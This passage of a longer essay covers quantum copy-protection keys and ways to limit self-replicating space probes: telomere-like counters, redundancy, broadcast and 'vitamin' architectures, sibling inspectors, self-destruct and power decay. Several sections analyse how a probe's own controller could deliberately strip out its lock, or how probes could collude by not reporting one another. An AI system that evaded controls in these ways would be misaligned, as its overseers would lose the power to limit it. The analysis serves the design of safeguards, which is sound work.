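The key consists of quantum tokens, each of which can sign either a 0 or a 1. Measuring a token one way gives a string from a hidden set, which counts as a signature on 0, while measuring it another way gives a string from a different hidden set, which counts as a signature on 1. Either measurement destroys the token, so nobody can get both signatures from it.

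To send a message, the broadcaster picks a random string of bits and locks the message so that only signatures on those bits open it. The receiver can use its tokens to open the lock without fully measuring them, so the key can be reused. If a pirate tried to turn one key into two, the broadcaster could test them with different strings, and together the two keys would have to supply signatures on both 0 and 1 from the same token.

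Coladangelo and colleagues proved that no efficient quantum algorithm can turn one key into two working ones, assuming quantum-resistant iO, one-way functions and extractable witness encryption. They describe the last of these as a very strong assumption. They also gave a version that replaced it with another kind of obfuscation and relied on a conjecture about the quantum states. Culf and Vidick later proved that conjecture. A 2025 scheme needs only iO and one-way functions.

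They also showed how to protect a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random, which could replace VideoCrypt's secret hash. A card built this way would come close to an ideal pay-TV card, because a pirate who opened one would still have only one working key. But he could still share its control words or restream the picture, because the proof limits only the number of working keys.

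Nobody can build such a card yet. Muraleedharan and colleagues at BTQ Technologies and QPerfect designed a quantum circuit for a related scheme, a signing key that works only once. They left out the obfuscation the scheme needs for security because even the best available method would have made the circuit too large. The original 2020 proposal for these keys had a critical flaw in its security proof, which other researchers repaired only in 2025.

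The card would also have to preserve its quantum state for years. In December 2024 Google reported an error-corrected qubit that lasted about 0.3 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the best individual qubit on the same chip. A group at Tsinghua University estimated in 2021 that a single trapped ion could hold a qubit for over an hour. But a key needs many qubits in a joint state, and the card must also calculate with them.

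Some quantum protection doesn't depend on hard mathematical problems. *Researchers Say New Quantum Encryption Method Can’t Be Copied* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) describes a preprint on encrypted messages that nobody can successfully copy, even with unlimited computing power. The scheme handles only a single one-bit message and doesn't prevent copying of the decryption key.

### Building the machine without the lock

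All these methods protect a secret or stop somebody from copying it. They do not help if the holder can build a machine that doesn't need the secret.

Suppose a printer works only if its cartridge proves that it came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer could obfuscate the test, split its key into shares and store the result in an uncopyable quantum state. Without learning the key, the owner could still replace the printer's control board with one that drives the same motors and print head and accepts any cartridge.

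According to *Cloning Games* (2023), copy protection is impossible for any function that can be efficiently learned from its inputs and outputs, because anyone who learns it can write their own version. A printer's control signals are easy to learn this way, but control words are not, because a viewer who has recorded a thousand of them still can't calculate the next.

The manufacturer could instead encrypt the control software and send the key only to approved customers, but one of those customers could decrypt the software and pass on copies with the test removed.

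## A self-replicating probe as the holder

A self-replicating space probe would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or a small moon, and use the material to build several more probes, which would leave for other stars and do the same. If its designers had added a lock to limit the number of copies, the probe would be the lock's holder and would also have to build the lock into each copy. The lock would have to work for thousands of years, and nobody from home could come to check it.

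John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, and Arthur Burks published the theory in 1966, after von Neumann's death. In the summer of 1980, a study by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education applied the idea to a factory on the Moon. The design appears in a chapter of NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The chapter's abstract, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes a factory that people would control remotely and could reprogram, and that would build duplicates that could replicate in turn. Freitas (1981), who co-edited the NASA report, described a version that would grow from a 100-ton "seed".

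Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. Ellery's *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) reported that his group had 3D-printed electric motors, a key component, but not a working computing device. Marinko's *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) questioned the idea after a career in industrial process engineering.

The interest in limiting such probes comes from an argument about extraterrestrial life. Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that another civilisation's probes would by now have spread through the Galaxy, so their absence from our solar system means nobody else exists to send them. Even slow probes would explore a significant fraction of the Galaxy within 18 million years, according to *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan–Tipler debate* (2022). Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. According to Ellery,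 they considered releasing such machines so irresponsible that no intelligent species would do it. Ellery thinks the machines would be too useful for people to give up, so designers will need a way to control them.

### The probe and the pirate

A probe would have several advantages over a pay-TV pirate:

| | Pay-TV pirate | Self-replicating probe |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Months or a few years before the next card swap | Centuries at each star |
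| Samples | Had to buy or collect genuine cards | Can build as many locks as its materials allow |
| Tools | Rented a focused ion beam machine or used needles | Carries a factory that makes the parts of a probe |
| Design of the lock | Had to reconstruct it from the chip | Carries the drawings |
| Issuer's response | New cards by post and frequent countermeasure broadcasts | Radio signals that take years to arrive, and no post |

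Extra time and specimens would make a pirate's usual work easier for the probe, but having the design drawings would make most of that work unnecessary. The probe could leave the lock out of its next copy instead of opening its own. Sky would have been in a similar position if it had hired pirates to manufacture its cards.

Designers could encrypt the drawings, but the factory would have to decrypt them to follow them, just as the Infineon chip had to decrypt instructions before its processor could run them. The probe would also have to maintain the lock. If an alarm's battery lasts ten years, the probe must replace it about 100 times in a millennium, and could disconnect the alarm any of those times.

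Data alone can't limit the number of copies either. A parent can give its offspring any key or licence it has, and can save a counter's value and restore it after the counter goes down. Quantum keys would be an exception, but nobody can store one for years.

### A counter that gets shorter

An accident could disable the lock, or the software that controls the probe could defeat it deliberately. *Self-replicating machines and risk*, an article from the nanotechnology institute Foresight, similarly distinguishes machines that run away by themselves from machines that somebody hijacks. It argues that the ability to replicate is a poor guide to either risk.

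Ellery designed a counter to prevent accidental runaway. He modelled it on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides and limit human cells to about 50 divisions. The counter works as follows:

1. The designers attach a row of blank memory cells to the memory that holds the building instructions, with one cell for each permitted round of copying.
2. At the start of each round, the parent physically removes one cell from its own row.
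3. It builds the offspring with rows of the same reduced length and copies the instructions into them.
4. When no cells remain, the probe can't start another round.

If every probe makes r copies in each round and keeps working, the population after i rounds is (1 + r)^i. With two copies a round, 13 rounds produce about 1.6 million probes. Ellery proposes 24 rounds to colonise the Galaxy and gives the resulting population as 424 billion, though the formula gives about 282 billion.

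Removing a physical cell is more reliable than changing a stored number. But the probe needs a second counter to stop it after two copies in a round. If that counter sticks, the parent can keep making copies without removing any more cells. Ellery compares this to cancer and adds a last safeguard, a computer virus that activates if a probe starts a third copy. The virus rewrites the probe's neural networks so that they can only reproduce their own settings. He considered setting every connection to zero instead, but thin metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits.

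Living cells also build their own locks, so cancer is useful evidence. According to Ellery, 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours use telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres again, and most of the others lengthen them by copying from other chromosomes. Tumours can switch to the second method when doctors target telomerase. But larger species do not seem to get more cancer than smaller ones, even though they have more cells, presumably because they have evolved better safeguards. Adding safeguards as a population grows can therefore work.

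### Perfect instructions, worn machines

Cells mutate, and natural selection favours those that escape the limit on division. Engineers can make mutations in digital instructions much rarer by storing each bit several times and regularly correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority.

Suppose a probe stores 21 copies of each bit and checks them once a year, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least 11 copies change in the same year, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻³⁹. For a trillion bits of instructions, the probability of any error in ten billion years is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that the checking circuit works. With any fixed number of copies, an error eventually becomes likely, but that could take far longer than the age of the universe.

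Designers can also make copying errors harmless. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Foresight Institute guidelines that recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any copying error randomises them. The factory would then produce nothing useful, instead of a slightly different probe that might lack the lock. Encryption would not stop the controller from changing the instructions deliberately, since the probe must have the key to read them.

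Even perfect instructions do not guarantee accurate machines. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considered a probe whose tools cut, weld and weigh with small errors. Those tools build the next generation's tools, so the errors can accumulate without a single bit changing in the computer. In his toy model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction S of its original quality and takes T years to make a copy:

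- S(n) = qⁿ
- T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the share of quality that survives each generation, k sets the speed of copying, and S_d is the quality below which copying stops. Kowald chose a loss of 5 per cent per generation, a minimum quality of 10 per cent and an initial copying time of 500 years. With these values, copying stops after 45 generations. If stars were five light years apart and probes travelled at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the probes would take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They would never get beyond 225 light years.

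This would limit a lineage without a lock, but only loosely. At Kowald's spacing, a sphere with a radius of 225 light years contains about 380,000 stars. Every probe in the model also declines at the same rate, whereas a line that lost 4 per cent per generation instead of 5 would continue for 56 generations, and its probes would spread furthest.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe whose errors settle at a stable level, as errors in living cells normally do. He thinks they would not want to, because better quality control slows copying and people care most about results within their own lifetimes. His explanation therefore depends on the designers' motives, and a controller with thousands of years available could add quality checks itself.

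Wear could also disable the lock long before it stopped the factory. The probe would then reproduce more easily than its siblings, whereas a bad drill might leave it unable to reproduce.

### How growth uses up a lock's reliability

The following calculation is an original illustration with made-up figures, since no published source gives a failure rate for such a lock. Suppose that:

- each lock fails by accident once per 10⁹ probe-years on average, where one probe working for one year counts as one probe-year;
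- the failures are independent;
- the descendants of one probe double in number every 100 years, and the lock's limit is high enough to allow this for several thousand years.

One probe on its own could expect to work for a billion years before its lock failed. But after t years there are 2^(t/100) probes, and together they have worked for

(100 / ln 2) × (2^(t/100) − 1) probe-years.

This reaches 10⁹ when t is about 2,300 years. By then there are roughly 7 million probes, and the chance that at least one lock has failed is 63 per cent. The descendants of a probe with a failed lock could then multiply without limit.

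If the designers make the lock 1,000 times more reliable, the lineage needs 1,000 times as many probe-years to produce a failure, but it gets them in ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The improvement adds only about 1,000 years. At Kowald's slower pace of roughly 1,000 years per generation, including travel, the first failure would come after about 19,000 years, and the better lock would add 10,000. Both times are short compared with the millions of years that probes would need to cross the Galaxy.

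Keeping the population small reduces the expected number of failures much more than improving the lock does. Suppose each probe makes two copies and then stops, and the lock allows nine generations after the founder. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or 1,023 probes. In 1,000 years they work for at most 1.023 million probe-years, so the expected number of failures is about 0.001. Over a million years it rises to about one, so the designers have to limit the probes' working lives as well as their number.

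Nobody could verify a failure rate this low by testing. To be 95 per cent confident of it, engineers would need about 3 billion probe-years without a failure, for example from 1,000 locks running for 3 million years. They would have to infer the rate from tests of parts and from theory, and an error in the theory would affect every lock.

### Shared flaws and deliberate attacks

The calculation above treats failures as independent, but every lock in a lineage may share the same design. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the design contains a flaw that will disable all the locks within 1,000 years. The chance of a runaway is then at least 1 per cent, about ten times the 0.1 per cent from independent failures, and making fewer probes does not reduce the risk from the shared flaw. Such a flaw can stay hidden for years, as the one in Infineon's signature software did.

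The designers could put two different locks on each probe, so that one flaw would not disable both. This would protect against accidents, but the same controller would build both locks and could leave both out.

A deliberate attack doesn't depend on the failure rate. If a controller could defeat its lock in three weeks, the limit would last three weeks from the start of the attack. A lock 1,000 times harder to defeat would hold for about 58 years against one probe, but a probe could build copies to share the work. Three weeks is an assumption, but Kuhn defeated the Dallas DS5002FP within months, without its drawings.

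The designers could try to build a controller that would never attempt this. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, suggest fixing the connections in a machine's neural networks before launch so that it cannot learn. They admit this is awkward, because the networks may need small adjustments for variations in manufacturing. They would also give the machines radio receivers but no transmitters, so that the machines could not pool their computing power. This would also stop one probe from telling the others how to defeat the lock.

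Their machines would work on the Moon, about a second from Earth by radio. An interstellar probe would need more independence. Kowald assumes it would examine each new system and decide what to build there. A controller able to do that might also be able to design a probe without a lock. It might never try, but its designers would then be relying on its goals, and the lock would guard only against accidents.

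### Instructions from home

A designer can withhold something the probe needs instead of adding a lock that the probe can leave out. Freitas and Merkle describe a broadcast architecture, in which the replicator holds no description of itself. An outside source sends instructions one at a time, and the machine follows them like a remote-controlled arm to build another arm. Living cells do something similar internally, since their protein-making machinery works from messages sent by the nucleus. Freitas and Merkle say the arrangement is safe because the replicator is physically separated from a resource it needs. For machines on Earth, they write that it "virtually eliminates" the likelihood of replication outside a controlled setting.

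The distance to nearby stars would not rule out this method. A message to a star five light years away and a reply would take ten years, while Kowald allows 500 years for making a copy. At 200 light years the exchange would take 400 years, still less than the copying time. If the people at home died out or stopped transmitting, copying would stop too.

The weakness is that the instructions for building a probe are the same every time, so a probe that recorded one complete set could replay it for every later copy. Viewers without a Sky card replayed recorded control words in much the same way, but the building instructions would never go out of date. The simplest replicators that Freitas and Merkle describe avoid the problem because they can't store data, but an interstellar probe would need memory to navigate and repair itself.

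Home could encrypt each transmission differently, but the factory would still need the decrypted instructions. Home also could not send countermeasures as DirecTV did, because a probe that had all the instructions would no longer need to listen.

### Parts that the factory cannot make

A physical part is harder to copy than a message. Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin architecture" for a design in which a replicator depends on supplied parts it cannot make, as our bodies depend on vitamins.

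Ellery and Eiben propose two such limits for a lunar factory. Salt is scarce on the Moon, so Earth would supply the sodium and chlorine that the factory needs to process materials for magnets, glass and silicone. The factory also needs tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium for motors, electronics and tools, and a depot at the lunar south pole would control the supply of these elements from asteroid material. Stopping either supply would prevent further replication. They note that the salt limit would not work on Mars, and that a central depot becomes a bottleneck as the number of factories grows.

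Ellery later wrote that only one of the safeguards in the earlier paper, error correction, would suit an interstellar probe. A probe chooses its own mining sites, and it would probably find sodium, chlorine and the metals in many planetary systems.

The missing part could instead be something difficult to manufacture, such as a computer chip. Ellery and Eiben planned to use vacuum tubes because a lunar factory could make them from local materials. They estimated that a simple processor needs about 2,200 logic gates and a modern computer about 500 million, so a tube version of the modern one would be enormous. Suppose each probe needs a modern chip to run its factory, and the founding probe carries 1,022 extra chips weighing ten grams each, or about 10 kilograms in total. Each parent divides its remaining chips among its offspring, and the lineage can never have more than 1,023 working probes.

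For this to work, the chip has to do computing that the probe can't do without. If it only approved each copy, the factory could build copies without it. The chips also have to survive for thousands of years, and any spares the designers add would raise the number of probes that could be built.

Freitas's paper discusses materials closure, the share of its own material that a factory can supply. Designers of a self-replicating factory normally want that share to be as high as possible, but this kind of limit requires them to leave a gap and hope that the probe can't close it. People went from the first vacuum-tube computers to the microprocessor in about 30 years, without having the plans in advance. A capable controller with a factory and several centuries might do the same, so the gap might only delay a deliberate attack. It would protect much better against accidents, because a random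 fault wouldn't produce a chip factory.

### Sibling inspectors and self-destruction

Probes could travel in pairs and regularly examine each other's locks. If each inspection caught 999 out of 1,000 accidental failures, and the two probes' faults were independent, the pair would be about as safe as a single probe with a lock 1,000 times more reliable. In the lineage of 1,023 probes, this would reduce the expected number of runaways in 1,000 years from about a thousandth to about a millionth.

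Inspection works less well against a deliberate attack. In a nuclear test ban, the inspectors come from a rival country with a reason to report cheating. Two probes with the same controller and goals would have the same reason to remove their locks, so they might not report each other. The designers could give them different controllers, but each would still have a factory and could build more probes without the other's help.

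Inspectors who had to travel between stars would arrive late. A probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes 500 years to cover five light years. If the runaway line doubled every 100 years, one unlocked probe would have become 32 by then, and some might have left. The probes would also be hard to find. Kowald notes that Freitas argued in 1983 that people would struggle to spot a probe even in our own solar system. If the inspectors multiplied to keep pace with the runaway line, they would break the limit they were enforcing.

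The Foresight guidelines also recommend audit trails, records that show how a line of machines has replicated. A probe would have to transmit its records for anyone on Earth to read them, which conflicts with Ellery and Eiben's proposal to equip probes only with receivers.

Unlike a smartcard, a probe always has power, so the alarm that triggers its self-destruction can run continuously. Designers would have to accept some false alarms. If a self-destruct mechanism went off by mistake once per 10,000 probe-years, about 100 of the 1,023 probes would destroy themselves over 1,000 years. That loss might be acceptable if the mechanism stopped accidental runaways.

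Using an explosive to destroy the code would be less effective against the probe's controller than against someone who steals a nuclear weapon. The thief would lose a bomb that he can't replace. A probe that lost a copy while experimenting on its lock could build another and leave out the explosive.

### Ending the lineage

Limiting each probe's working life would keep the total number of probe-years small. The Foresight guidelines suggest programming termination dates into replicators. A date in software is only a check against a clock, which an accident or the controller could change.

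A physical process, such as the wear of EEPROM or the decay of a radioactive power source, would be harder to reset. Plutonium-238, which already powers spacecraft, loses half its power every 88 years. After 1,000 years it produces less than a two-thousandth of its original power, so a probe that depended on it would stop long before then. The designers would have to prevent the probe from switching to sunlight or another fuel, but a probe with a general-purpose factory could probably make the switch.

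A simpler way to limit replication is to send out probes without factories. Freitas and Merkle recommend keeping replicators in controlled surroundings on Earth and using them to make simpler products that can't replicate. Ellery and Eiben consider a similar arrangement, with one central plant and a kill switch, as the most aggressive way to prevent runaway replication. For space travel, this would mean building all the probes near home. A plant that made one probe a year would take just over 1,000 years to build 1,023 probes.

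The designers would give up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-replication, and every probe would have to make the whole journey from home. They might not mind much if Kowald is right that people care little about results beyond their own lifetimes, since a probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need 20,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away.

A probe without a factory might still carry repair tools and a capable controller, and could try to build a factory with them. It would have to start with much less than the 100 tons Freitas assumed for a lunar factory, and without the drawings if the designers had kept them at home. The central plant could still replicate, but its owners could guard it and repair its locks themselves.
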